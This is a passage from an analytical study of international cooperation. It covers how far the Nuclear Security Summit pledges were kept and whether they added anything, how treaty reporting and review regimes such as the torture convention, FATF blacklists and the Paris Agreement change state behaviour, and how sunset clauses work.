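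The most ambitious joint pledge, or "gift basket," came from the 2014 summit in The Hague. Its 35 signatories promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's voluntary security recommendations and to let outside experts review their security arrangements periodically. Russia and Pakistan refused to sign, so the text could not have passed by consensus. But China and India, which had avoided such initiatives, joined in 2016.

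Some baskets contained little. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2015), an earlier study of 15 baskets, found that those with clear outcomes and some plan for follow-up did better than those with vague promises and no timetable. This is a judgement by close observers, who did not score the baskets. Setting a date did not guarantee success. European countries had aimed to stop using highly enriched uranium to make medical isotopes by 2015, but by early that year they expected to need until at least 2017, a delay that the clear target made easy to see.

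The organisers expected leaders to account for their pledges at the next summit, about two years later, which gave officials a deadline. Governments rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 Seoul summit, but more than 90 per cent of participants submitted their own reports that year and again in 2014. Tobey points out that the series was unusual in combining regular meetings with an expected end, and the leaders did end it in 2016.

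### What the summits produced

Published totals differ widely. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) reports the highest figure, more than 935 commitments by 53 states, an average of about 18 each. The table compares it with counts from *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit* (Davenport, 2012), the official Nuclear Security Summit website, the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) and *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016).

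| What the source counted | Figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| National pledges, 2010 | 60 | Cann and colleagues, March 2016 |
| | 67, by 30 countries | Davenport, March 2012 |
| | more than 70, by 32 countries | Nuclear Security Summit website |
| 2010 pledges completed before the Seoul summit | about 80%, with 16% in progress | Cann and colleagues, March 2012 |
| | more than 90% | Cann and colleagues, March 2016 |
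| National pledges, 2016 | nearly 90 | White House, March 2016 |
| | about 12 | Tobey, September 2016 |
| | more than 100 | Kutchesfahani and colleagues, July 2018 |
| National pledges, all four summits | nearly 300 | Tobey, September 2016 |
| | more than 935 | Kutchesfahani and colleagues, July 2018 |
| Gift baskets, 2012 and 2014 | 13 and 14 | Cann and colleagues, March 2016 |
| Gift baskets, 2016 | 18, plus 9 joint statements | Malin and Roth, June 2016 |
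| | 12 | Kutchesfahani and colleagues, July 2018 |

The total of 935 is much larger than the others because it rests mainly on the progress reports, in which governments listed what they had done as well as what they intended to do. Algeria's entries, for example, include IAEA workshops it had hosted. Nobody can work out from this total how many promises governments kept, because many of the entries were finished before anyone announced them. The figure of 80 per cent for 2010 is more useful because it is based on a check of each pledge in a published list. The later figure of more than 90 per cent may include a few pledges that governments completed in the last weeks before Seoul.

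The physical results are easier to interpret. In their 2016 report, Cann and colleagues count 32 countries with weapons-usable material in 2010 and 24 at the end of 2015. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count 22 in 2018 and compare it with an earlier total of more than 50, but that peak came long before the summits, so the summits did not cause most of the decline since then. Estimates of how many countries cleared out all their material in the summit years range from 12 (Cann and colleagues) to 18 (Malin and Roth). The White House counted 14 countries and Taiwan. Counters had to decide when to start and whether to include countries that never attended, and they differ on whether a country with a few hundred grams of scrap counts as cleared.

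Governments also ratified more treaties. The main international convention on protecting nuclear material originally covered only material in international transport. Its members agreed in 2005 on an amendment extending it to domestic storage and use, but so few had ratified the amendment by 2009 that it was far from taking effect. Holgate says ratifications quadrupled after that year, while Kutchesfahani and colleagues put the increase at fivefold by 2016. The amendment entered into force in May 2016. The United States, the host, promised in 2010 to speed up its own ratification, but two years later Congress had still not passed the necessary law.

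### How much would have happened anyway?

The *follow-through rate* is the share of pledges that governments carry out by a stated date. It does not measure *additionality*, which is whether an action would have happened without the forum. If governments keep 16 of 20 pledges, the follow-through rate is 80 percent, even if they had already planned 10 of those 16 actions before anyone proposed a summit and only the other six could be additional.

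- Follow-through rate: 16 ÷ 20 = 80 per cent.
- Share of pledges that the summit added: (16 − 10) ÷ 20 = 30 per cent.

Downs and colleagues object that compliance rates may be high because states promise only what they already intended to do. This objection concerns the gap between these two figures.

The gap was certainly above zero in 2010, because the organisers allowed leaders to present steps they had recently completed. At least seven of the "completed" pledges in the 2012 assessment were finished before the summit opened:

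- Finland had already received its IAEA security review in June 2009.
- Britain had ratified the treaty against nuclear terrorism that September.
- Armenia had passed its export law in November.
- The United Arab Emirates and Italy had signed agreements on radiation detectors at ports.
- Egypt had passed a nuclear law.
- Chile had sent away the last of its uranium.

About 54 of the 67 pledges were complete by early 2012, so removing these seven leaves 47, or 70 per cent of the total. That is only a rough upper estimate, because some of the 47 also had earlier origins. At the summit, for instance, the United States and Russia signed a protocol to their 2000 agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium. On the other hand, Chile may have hurried its shipment to have something to announce.

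Uranium removals are a better test of the summits' effect, because American officials also helped countries that did not attend. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their last highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. Five (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never attended a summit. American removal programmes had already brought nearly two tonnes of material to secure storage by the end of 2008. Conversions of research reactors to safer fuel fell from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the five years after, although Tobey adds that some of the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert and that more reactors closed.

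The treaty figures are more favourable to the summits. Of the 53 participants, 18 had ratified the amendment before the first meeting, and about 30 of the other 35 did so by mid-2018. Among all other countries, 16 had ratified beforehand and 52 did so afterwards, which is fewer than half of those remaining. Participants therefore ratified at roughly twice the rate of other countries. Some of the difference comes from which countries were invited, since those with nuclear material have more reason to care about the treaty. The summits may also have encouraged some non-participants to ratify, which would make the true effect larger than this comparison suggests.

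Tobey's account suggests that the summits mainly made governments act sooner, an effect that a count of added pledges misses. If a summit leads a government to remove its uranium in 2012 instead of 2015, it adds no removal but eliminates three years of risk. Ukraine shows why the timing can matter. In December 2010, American officials announced the removal of 50 kilograms of fresh uranium fuel from three Ukrainian sites, including a university in Sevastopol, in Crimea. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Nobody knows when the fuel would have left without the summit, but a delay of a few years would have left the Sevastopol fuel in a city under occupation.

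The people who produced these figures mostly wanted the summits to succeed. The 2012 count came from the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American groups that campaign on nuclear dangers, and the White House was reporting on its own project. Holgate wrote the opening essay for the 2018 report. The researchers worked from public documents, mostly published by the governments concerned, and for the later reports they invited embassies to correct their countries' entries. They marked Belgium's pledge of $300,000 to the IAEA as complete after the agency listed Belgium as a contributor, although the agency does not publish the amounts. Still, they set out their evidence for each country, so a sceptic can check it. Governments may also have taken steps in secret, which would make the published count too low.

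Even the White House claimed only that the progress "would almost certainly not all have transpired" without the pressure of summits, which leaves open how much would have happened anyway. No study has directly estimated the share due to the summits. The evidence supports an effect on the timing of removals and probably on ratifications, but the follow-through rate overstates both.

### Did the pledges touch the hardest problems?

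Governments chose their own pledges and preferred easier ones. Davenport wrote in 2012 that keeping every commitment would accomplish only a small fraction of the work needed to secure the world's nuclear material. Military programmes hold about 83 per cent of that material, and almost all the concrete pledges concerned the rest. Malin and Roth conclude that governments often went for "low-hanging fruit" at the summits. They found that at least six countries still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities in 2016, after six years of summits. Russia, which has the largest stock, did not attend that year's summit.

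Egel (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, favors the opt-in approach because a government can contribute what its circumstances allow without waiting for everyone to agree. She also asks whether the approach can produce bigger contributions over time or mainly helps when easy steps are available. The summits ended too soon to settle this. But the size of the pledges matters less if the easy steps are also important. Removing a few kilograms of uranium from a poorly guarded university reactor, for example, may be simple and still prevent a theft.

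### Voluntary partnerships that produced less

Other summits have asked for voluntary pledges and got worse results. At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, governments agreed on few new binding targets, and the organisers promoted partnerships among governments, companies and campaign groups as an additional outcome. Partners registered more than 300 of them with a UN commission, on subjects such as water, energy and farming. *Public–Private Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (Pattberg, Biermann and colleagues, 2012) compared the partnerships' aims with their results. More than a third showed no activity or measurable output. About another quarter were active, but their work did not match their stated aims.

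Chan, Hale and colleagues (2022) used a similar test in *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits*, which studied joint climate initiatives launched around international summits from 2014 onwards. Many of these initiatives involved cities and companies. They tended to produce more as they got older, but many still fell short of their goals, and developing countries benefited less than the announcements implied. Both studies measured outputs such as publications, training and projects, not whether poverty or emissions fell.

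| Feature | Nuclear house gifts | Johannesburg partnerships and climate initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the pledge | one named government | a coalition, sometimes of dozens of organisations |
| What it covers | usually one action with a clear end | often a broad programme |
| How it originates | the host's diplomats ask for it, country by country | organisers invite offers and accept most of them |
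| Resources | American or other outside help is often available | many partners start without secure funding |
| Follow-up | leaders meet again in about two years | partners report voluntarily to a UN register |

The first two differences in the table make house gifts easier to keep and to check. If a government promises to ship 18 kilograms of uranium abroad, it either does so or does not, and everyone knows which government to ask. A partnership of thirty organisations that promises to improve access to clean water can fail without any member breaking its word. The vaguer nuclear gift baskets had the same problem despite the leaders' attention, which supports this explanation.

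The comparison is not quite fair to Johannesburg. Tobey stresses that nuclear security is an unusually favourable subject for voluntary action. Guarding uranium, like clearing minefields, makes a country safer whatever its neighbours do, and the country loses no trade or military advantage by acting first. Countries gain less from being the first to cut emissions. Campaigners also judged the nuclear pledges by whether governments had completed specific actions, while academics judged the Johannesburg partnerships by whether they were producing what their aims required. Nuclear pledges would probably score lower on the academics' test, and some partnerships would probably score higher on the campaigners' test if they had promised only a specific action, such as a single training course.

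The effect of the diplomatic effort is harder to judge because the organisers always combined it with an invitation to meet other leaders. When American officials lobbied for similar pledges at an IAEA ministerial meeting in December 2016, after the summits had ended, they got few. They offered much the same help, but no president was waiting to hear what the ministers had pledged.

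## Reporting and review: when it changes behaviour and when it becomes paperwork

Few forums can count on presidents to ask one another about their promises every two years, as the nuclear summits did. Most rely on written reports in which governments describe what they have done to keep an agreement. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) cites a random sample of UN treaties in which a little over half depended on monitoring by the states themselves, by third parties, or by both. Of 227 arms control agreements, 85 had no check more intrusive than self-reporting.

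Governments can keep filing reports for years without anyone using them. In 1956 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked members to report every three years on how they were applying the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Forty-one states, half the membership, replied in the first round and 67 in the second, but the Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory look. The council asked for a new cycle of reports in 1965, and the sub-commission that received them generally did not read them. A high return rate therefore shows only that governments are following the procedure.

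### The ladder of reporting

Forums can use information about their members in five ways, each of which puts more pressure on a government than the last. The table presents them as successive steps, although a forum can skip some.

| Step | What goes in | Who reads it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | a government's own account of its laws, figures and actions | the secretariat, other governments and sometimes the public | governments leave out embarrassing facts, file late or don't file |
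| Expert check | the report, plus evidence from inspectors, researchers or campaigners | independent specialists | the experts lack time, access or permission to judge |
| Peer review | the report, any expert findings, and other governments' questions | officials from other states | allies go easy on each other and rivals score points |
| Published rating | a verdict on each country against a common standard | journalists, voters, investors and ministers | governments improve the mark without improving the practice |
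| Consequence | the rating, plus a penalty or the loss of something valuable | whoever controls the money, trade or privileges | members spare powerful states, and isolated ones have little left to lose |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declare their stocks and international inspectors visit the declared sites. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none has ever done so. At the World Trade Organization, governments question each other about their trade policies in regular public reviews. Under the rules, these reviews are not meant for enforcement, and Creamer and Simmons remark that almost nothing is known about their effects. The Toronto researchers' G20 compliance scores carry no consequences.

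### Does reporting reduce torture?

Governments that join the UN Convention against Torture must report within a year and then every four years. A committee of independent experts questions their officials in Geneva and publishes recommendations. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 members had never filed a first report, and another 37 had a later report overdue. Somalia's first report was 26 years late.

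Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied 154 member states from 1988 to 2014. They scored each country's treatment of people by combining evidence on torture, killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention. A score of zero is the average, and one unit is one standard deviation.

The main difficulty is that governments willing to reduce torture may also report more, so lower levels of torture in reporting countries may have nothing to do with the reports. Creamer and Simmons dealt with this by estimating how likely each country was to undergo review in each year, given its wealth, population, institutions, treaty commitments, past rights record and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to countries that were reviewed when review was unlikely, or not reviewed when it was likely.

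In a made-up example of the weighting, ten countries have strong institutions and would improve by 3 points without a review, while ten have weak institutions and would improve by 1. A review adds 1 point for either kind of country, but eight of the strong countries and only two of the weak ones are reviewed.

| | Average gain, reviewed | Average gain, not reviewed | Apparent effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
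| Simple comparison | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Weighted comparison | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In the weighted row, each country counts in inverse proportion to its chance of ending up in its group, reviewed or unreviewed. Weak countries had a 20 per cent chance of review, so each of the two reviewed counts five times. Strong countries had an 80 per cent chance, so each one reviewed counts 1.25 times. Strong and weak countries then have equal weight in both groups, and the comparison recovers the true effect of 1 point.

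In the real data, a single review made little difference, with an estimate of 0.15 that was barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional review in a country's history was associated with a score 0.235 higher two years later, a statistically significant result. Creamer and Simmons compare this increase with Argentina's gain of 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was purging the military and police leadership.

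Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as a new justice minister who is determined both to report and to reform. Creamer and Simmons therefore calculated how large a hidden advantage reviewed countries could have had before the finding lost significance. The limit is about 0.1 at the usual 5 per cent level and 0.16 at the looser 10 per cent level. This is modest protection, since Argentina's score moved by more than 0.1 in one year. They also found that governments with good records were no more likely to report, and that the countries that never reported began with better scores than the others and were later overtaken. Reporting therefore probably does not just identify well-behaved states, though it could still identify states that were about to improve.

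The finding is more believable given how the pressure works. Between 2007 and 2014 the committee typically received more than five "shadow reports", alternative accounts by campaign groups and others, for every state report. In fifteen Latin American countries, newspapers wrote most about the treaty in the year of a review and kept up some coverage afterwards. In 2004 the committee urged Argentina to set up a national body to inspect prisons. Congress did little until 2012, when UN experts visited and a senator warned his colleagues that the experts would return. Congress then passed the bill to create the body.

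Chile shows the limits of treaty review. In 2009 the UN Committee against Torture asked it to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the Convention against Torture. Legislators cited that request when they introduced a bill in 2014. The bill became law in 2016, but only after the senate had dropped an article ruling out amnesties and time limits on prosecuting torture. Review is also weakest in countries where torture is systematic, because local groups are reluctant to write shadow reports about their governments.

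Creamer and Simmons (2020) looked for the same process under four human rights treaties, on civil and political rights, women's rights, torture and children's rights. They scored every report for candour and for how well it answered the committee's previous recommendations, and found that both had generally improved. They suggest that officials learn what the treaty requires, ministries get better at collecting data, campaigners and journalists use the findings, and courts cite them. They did not test whether any of these leads to better treatment, and they rely on their earlier work to address the possibility that the states that report are those already willing to improve. Reports may also have improved partly because the mix of reporting states changed. Autocracies often submit reports that whitewash their records, while new democracies report less often but more frankly.

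### Blacklists and bankers

The Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989 for a single year, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Roughly every ten years, a team of experts checks each country's laws and then visits to see how they work in practice. Members discuss the team's report and decide whether to put the country on one of two public lists. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study of the lists, explains that the grey list names countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under closer monitoring. The black list names high-risk countries, and the task force calls for action against them.

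Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that blacklists work by prompting private international banks to move money out of listed countries, which makes it more expensive to ignore the rules. According to UCLA's summary of her later book, banks inside the listed country then lobby for new laws. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime.

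Selection works differently here because the Task Force chooses which countries to list, and a government cannot avoid listing by staying silent. Morse's analysis of bank lending used quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 to compare each country with itself before and after listing, allowing for trends over time. After listing, cross-border bank liabilities fell by about 14 per cent. But the problem of willing states remains, because countries on the grey list have already promised reform at a high political level, and countries with weak laws have the most laws left to pass.

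Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) have since challenged the evidence about banks. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, they questioned whether markets punish listed countries at all. They found that missing economic data had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in Morse's model. With all 47 included, the fall shrank to 2 or 3 per cent and could have been due to chance. They also found no significant harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid. However, records of payments between banks show up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments arriving in newly greylisted countries.

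Case-Ruchala and Nance think bankers pay little attention to these lists because they have dozens of others and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers. Yet officials fear being listed, and one compared it to "a gun to the head". Case-Ruchala and Nance call the lists a rational myth, Meyer and Rowan's term for a procedure that people accept as effective without checking. The threat can still change laws if governments believe in it, but it may stop working if they learn that being listed does them little harm.

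Changing laws has also proved easier than changing what banks do. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) notes that 96 per cent of states fully or largely comply with the rule that money laundering must be a crime. But researchers posing as customers found that banks often fail to screen people as the law requires, and wealthy countries were among the worst. This is decoupling within countries, since parliaments adopt rules that banks often don't apply.

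The Task Force's harshest measure, a call for countermeasures, works least well on the states that receive it. Only Iran and North Korea have faced one, and both were already under heavy sanctions. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* records that Iran reported four times between January 2024 and August 2025 with no material change.

| Study | Design | Main result | Treatment of willing states | Main weakness |
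|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creamer and Simmons, 2019 | 154 states, 1988–2014, weighted by their chance of review | each further review goes with a score 0.235 higher | weighting, plus a test for hidden differences | cannot measure a government's intention to reform |
| Creamer and Simmons, 2020 | scored reports under four treaties and traced how people used them | franker and more responsive reports | relies on their earlier findings | does not test cause and effect |
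| Morse, 2019 | compared countries before and after listing | less bank lending and more laws on terrorist financing | the Task Force, not the government, decides who is listed | the lending result shrinks in a larger sample |

### The Universal Periodic Review: everyone attends

The Universal Periodic Review of human rights, which Charlesworth and Larking used to study ritualism, has better attendance than the torture committee. Every UN member took part in the first cycle, which ended in 2012, and in the second. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but attended that October. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025.

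The review is mainly a peer review, in which delegations question a government for about three and a half hours. When a hundred delegations want to speak, each has around two minutes or less, enough time to praise the government and make a couple of recommendations. The average government received about 110 recommendations in the first cycle and more than 180 in the second, and governments accepted roughly three-quarters of them. Accepting is easy when a delegation asks a state to "continue its efforts" on something it is already doing.

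Libya's 2010 review by the UN Human Rights Council is a well-known example of ritualism. In November of that year, delegations followed the procedure correctly, and many praised the human rights record of Muammar Gaddafi's government. Three months later, its forces were shooting protesters, and on 1 March 2011 the UN General Assembly suspended Libya from the council.

Some evidence points the other way. UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the Universal Periodic Review, reported in 2014 that governments had acted at least partly on 48 per cent of the recommendations it checked, about halfway to their next review. The figure does not show how many of those actions were already planned, a question Downs and colleagues would raise. Campaigners can submit evidence, but they cannot speak in the main session, where only governments ask questions. Creamer and Simmons think that the treaty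 committees have more expertise and a better dialogue with governments, and see the review as a supplement to the committees' work. They also argue that officials who think they are performing a ritual can still be drawn into a real discussion, which is possible but hard to test.

### Biological weapons: forms that few people read

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. In 1986 its members made a political commitment, outside the treaty itself, to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion, and they expanded the reporting forms in 1991. By 15 April each year, each government is supposed to declare its high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

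About a third of the members sent in forms in the mid-2000s. In recent years, just over 100 of the nearly 190 members have done so, a little more than half. Online filing and help from richer members have probably contributed to the rise.

More forms have not turned the exchange into a review. The convention's small support unit collects and distributes the forms but has no authority to assess them. Many governments let only other members see theirs, and the UN does not routinely translate them. Governments do not have to answer questions about their forms and face no consequences if they send none.

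Declarations can prove little, as the Soviet case shows. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange of declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention from 1987 while running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. Russia did not acknowledge the programme in its declaration until 1992, after defectors had revealed much of it and the Soviet state had collapsed.

The forms do some good. To fill them in, a government has to find out which of its laboratories handle dangerous germs, and a false declaration can later embarrass the state that made it. But the forms were meant to reassure members about their rivals, and a member learns very little about a rival from them.

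### The Paris cycle

Governments built the Paris Agreement of 2015 around reports because they could not agree on binding targets. Each party submits a climate plan every five years, and each plan should go further than the last. Every two years, each party also files a transparency report on its emissions and progress. A *global stocktake* every five years assesses the world's overall progress, in time to inform the next plans. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and the second is due to end in 2028.

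About 195 parties had to submit their latest plans, which run to 2035, by 10 February 2025, but governments treated the deadline as optional.

| Date | Parties that had submitted a plan |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (the deadline) | 13 |
| End of September 2025 | 64 |
| End of COP30, November 2025 | about 120 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

Most parties eventually submitted their climate plans, despite the late start. Many finished them in the weeks before the COP30 conference in Belém, where a minister without one would have faced awkward questions. A conference can give governments a deadline for work at home even when it produces few decisions.

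The transparency reports followed a similar course. The first were due at the end of 2024, and fewer than half of the parties filed on time. More than 100 had filed by the end of 2025. The second set is due on 31 December 2026, so the coming weeks will show whether governments that were late the first time now file on time.

The cycle has changed what governments know and publish. Many developing countries that had seldom compiled regular emissions figures now have staff who do so. More of the plans cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Courts have also begun to use the agreement, much as Creamer and Simmons describe for human rights. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments' plans must reflect their highest possible ambition.

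Reporting and review under the Paris Agreement has done much less to close the gap between countries' plans and the agreed goal. Plans that 113 parties had submitted or announced by November 2025 implied emissions about 12 per cent below 2019 levels in 2035. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a global cut of about 60 per cent over the same period. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025. The United States submitted a plan in December 2024, under President Biden, and left the agreement in January 2026.

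The weakness comes partly from how governments designed the review. Experts check each transparency report but may not say whether a country's target is adequate. Other governments may then ask questions in a session that the rules describe as facilitative. The stocktake judges adequacy only for the world as a whole, so no government has to accept responsibility for the shortfall. A compliance committee can contact a party that fails to file, but it cannot impose penalties. Campaign groups rate individual countries, but their ratings have no official standing.

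Negotiators had a good reason for this, since governments such as China, India and the United States would probably not have joined an agreement under which foreign experts graded their targets. A stricter review of fewer emitters might have achieved less. The Paris cycle might also work slowly, as the torture reviews seem to. Creamer and Simmons found that a first torture review had little effect, and most countries have filed only one transparency report under Paris.

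### What separates the cases

| Case | Evidence from outside the government | Verdict on each country | Follow-up | Clearest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture convention | yes, from campaign groups | detailed recommendations | same committee, about every four years | modest gains after repeated reviews |
| Money-laundering lists | yes, from visiting experts | public listing | regular checks until removal | new laws |
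| Universal Periodic Review | yes, but governments ask the questions | many recommendations of mixed quality | every four and a half years | some action, cause uncertain |
| Biological weapons forms | none required | none | none | better national records |
| Paris cycle | expert check of the figures | none on adequacy | reports every two years | more plans and better data |

Reporting is more likely to change behaviour when somebody other than the government can contradict the report and return later to ask about the same problem. The torture convention's committee did this to Argentina, and the Task Force does it to every greylisted country, but nobody does it with the biological weapons forms. The share of governments that take part is a weaker predictor. The Universal Periodic Review has the best attendance, but the torture convention has some of the strongest evidence of results, even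 though more than a third of its members were behind with their reports.

Reporting also works better when reviewers ask for something they can check. A country can show a reviewer the text of a law it has passed. Police conduct in a cell or a bank's treatment of a rich customer is much harder to check, which helps explain why the Task Force has changed laws more than banking practice. The nuclear pledges likewise worked best when they named one action with a clear end.

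Researchers disagree about whether ratings help. Creamer and Simmons advise the human rights committees against grades, because governments scrambling to avoid low marks could spoil the frank discussion that persuades officials. Morse's results suggest that a public list can move governments faster than discussion does. Both may be right about their own subjects. A list works well when a legislature can meet the standard by passing a few laws, particularly if ministers fear that being listed will hurt their banks. Discussion is more useful when a ministry has to change how thousands of officials behave and needs advice on how to do it. Neither works well on a government that has silenced its critics and expects nothing from other countries.

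Reporting is harder for small and poor states. A government that joined all nine core UN human rights treaties and reported on each every four years would write more than two reports a year, not counting the Universal Periodic Review, the biological weapons forms and the climate reports. A large foreign ministry can give each one its own team, but in a small state the same few officials may write them all. Creamer and Simmons found that richer countries are much more likely to report, and that having a national human rights institution also helps under some treaties. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) adds that governments report more when their neighbours do.

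Creamer and Simmons doubt that officials are simply tired of reporting, because states that join more treaties are more likely to file reports. They blame a lack of capacity, which calls more for help with statistics and drafting than for fewer reviews. They see some merit in reviews by video link for governments that cannot afford to send many officials to Geneva. But they oppose merging all of a country's reviews into one, because each subject would get less public attention. They also oppose reviewing each country only every eight years, because the results depend on repeated reviews.

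Another answer is to ask small states for less. The Paris rules let the least developed countries and small island states file transparency reports when they choose. This does little harm, since those countries produce a small share of the world's emissions. The Task Force can exempt small states less easily, because even a very small country with lax banking rules can attract criminal money from abroad.

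## Sunset clauses and planned endings

Governments often start review cycles and forums but seldom close them. By rule or habit, most forums keep meeting unless their members agree to stop, and few governments will make the effort to end one. A *sunset clause* reverses this default by ending the forum or agreement on a set date unless its members renew it, so those who want it to continue have to find the support.

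### What an end date changes

In the earlier model, ten governments kept attending a fruitless series of meetings because none wanted to be the only one absent. An end date removes that difficulty by ending the series for all ten at once.

The effect of a sunset clause depends heavily on the renewal rule. The table shows how many of ten governments must support a forum for it to continue if all the others actively oppose it.

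| If members do nothing, the forum | To change that, they need | Supporters needed to keep it alive |
|---|---|---|
| continues | consensus to end it | 1 |
| continues | a majority to end it | 5 |
| ends | a majority to renew it | 6 |
| ends | consensus to renew it | 10 |

Governments that don't care about a forum rarely oppose its renewal, because objecting may cause as much offence as staying away. Renewal by consensus is therefore almost automatic when members are bored, though a single member with a grievance can make it very difficult. An end date would close more idle forums if renewal required active support, such as a recorded majority vote or pledges of money from a minimum number of members.

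### Why states limit their agreements

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that a limited term can make cooperation last longer. States often cannot predict how they will share the benefits of an agreement, because prices move or a rule works differently than they expected. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) presents a formal model in which states learn the actual division of benefits from experience and then renegotiate.

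Suppose two states each gain 5 a year from an agreement, but after five years the market changes, and one then gains 12 a year while the other loses 2. If the agreement is permanent, the losing state does better by breaking it, and together they lose the 10 a year it produced. If it expires in the fifth year, they can renegotiate and return to 5 each. If the market hadn't changed, the effort of renegotiating would only have produced the same terms. Koremenos therefore expects end dates where the future is hard to predict, rather than in every agreement.

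The main example in Koremenos (2019), *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could agree because the quotas were temporary. Governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States joined mainly to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, and Koremenos doubts that it would have accepted a permanent cartel. The agreement was no longer needed once the problem had gone, which she compares to a patient who stops visiting the hospital because a broken limb has healed.

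In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examines 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security between 1925 and 2004. Most had an end date, including over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. One set of coders judged how uncertain the future was for each agreement, and a separate set recorded its terms. Agreements made under high uncertainty were more likely to have an end date.

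An end date may also make an agreement easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. A government that expects an agreement to last indefinitely has more reason to hold out for better terms.

These findings support the claim that states choose end dates deliberately. They are weaker evidence that end dates make cooperation last, because states may choose them for subjects on which they already cooperate well. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the choice depends on the treaties and institutions states already have, as well as on uncertainty. Koremenos studied written agreements, so her figures do not cover summit series.

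### How end dates fail

Renewal can become routine. In March 1964 the UN Security Council sent peacekeepers to Cyprus for three months, and it has renewed their mandate ever since. Each renewal may well have been right, since Cyprus is still divided. But the Council has done so this often that an outsider can infer little from another vote about whether members considered an alternative.

If renewing a forum requires every member's agreement, a government that has no objection to the forum can still block renewal until it gets something else it wants.

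The most serious way a sunset clause can fail is by ending a body that members still need. From 2009, a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, under a mandate that the Security Council renewed every year. In March 2024, after the panel had begun to report on evidence of North Korean arms reaching Russia, Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed a month later. Eleven governments set up a replacement outside the UN, but it lacks the panel's official standing. End dates are especially risky for inspectors, because the states they criticise may get a vote on whether they continue.

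### Thirty years of temporary mandates

The Financial Action Task Force, which publishes the money-laundering lists, worked under temporary mandates for its first thirty years. The G7 created it in 1989 for one year. Its members then extended its mandate several times, at first for five years and later for eight. The last fixed term was due to end in 2020, but in April 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended.

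Some of the renewals came with real changes. In 1998 ministers agreed to add members and build a worldwide network of regional bodies, and the 2012 mandate followed a thorough revision of the Task Force's standards. But the largest change came in the middle of a term, in October 2001, when the members added terrorist financing to the Task Force's work weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington.

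Renewal was never in serious doubt, so the end dates did more to make ministers meet than to threaten the body with closure. Under the 2019 mandate ministers still meet regularly, having agreed to do so every two years from 2022. Since 2019 the Task Force has suspended Russia's membership and shortened the interval between country evaluations from about ten years to six. It shows no sign of slackening, although seven years is a short time to judge by. Visits by outside experts and the threat of listing probably did more to keep it active than the end dates.

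### Did a permanent treaty cost non-nuclear states their leverage?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required a majority of its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, so it would not end automatically. The negotiators settled on this arrangement because the United States and the Soviet Union had wanted a permanent treaty in the 1960s, while Italy and West Germany resisted giving up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how the world would change.

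At the 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Canada collected signatures from more than 100 of the 178 parties in favor of an indefinite extension. Indonesia and others preferred successive 25-year terms but could see they would lose a vote, so the conference adopted the indefinite extension without one. In return, non-nuclear states got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

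Much of what was promised has not happened. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and they have still not started talks on fissile material for weapons. Critics conclude that the non-nuclear states gave up their only strong bargaining position for promises they could not enforce. With a 25-year extension, the nuclear powers would have had to win another majority around 2020.

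The record before 1995 makes this argument less convincing. The world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, while the treaty still had a deadline. The non-nuclear states won concessions when the deadline was close, but a distant deadline seems to have done little for them. Their threat to let the treaty lapse was also hard to believe, because most of them value it for restraining their neighbours and would have harmed themselves by ending it.

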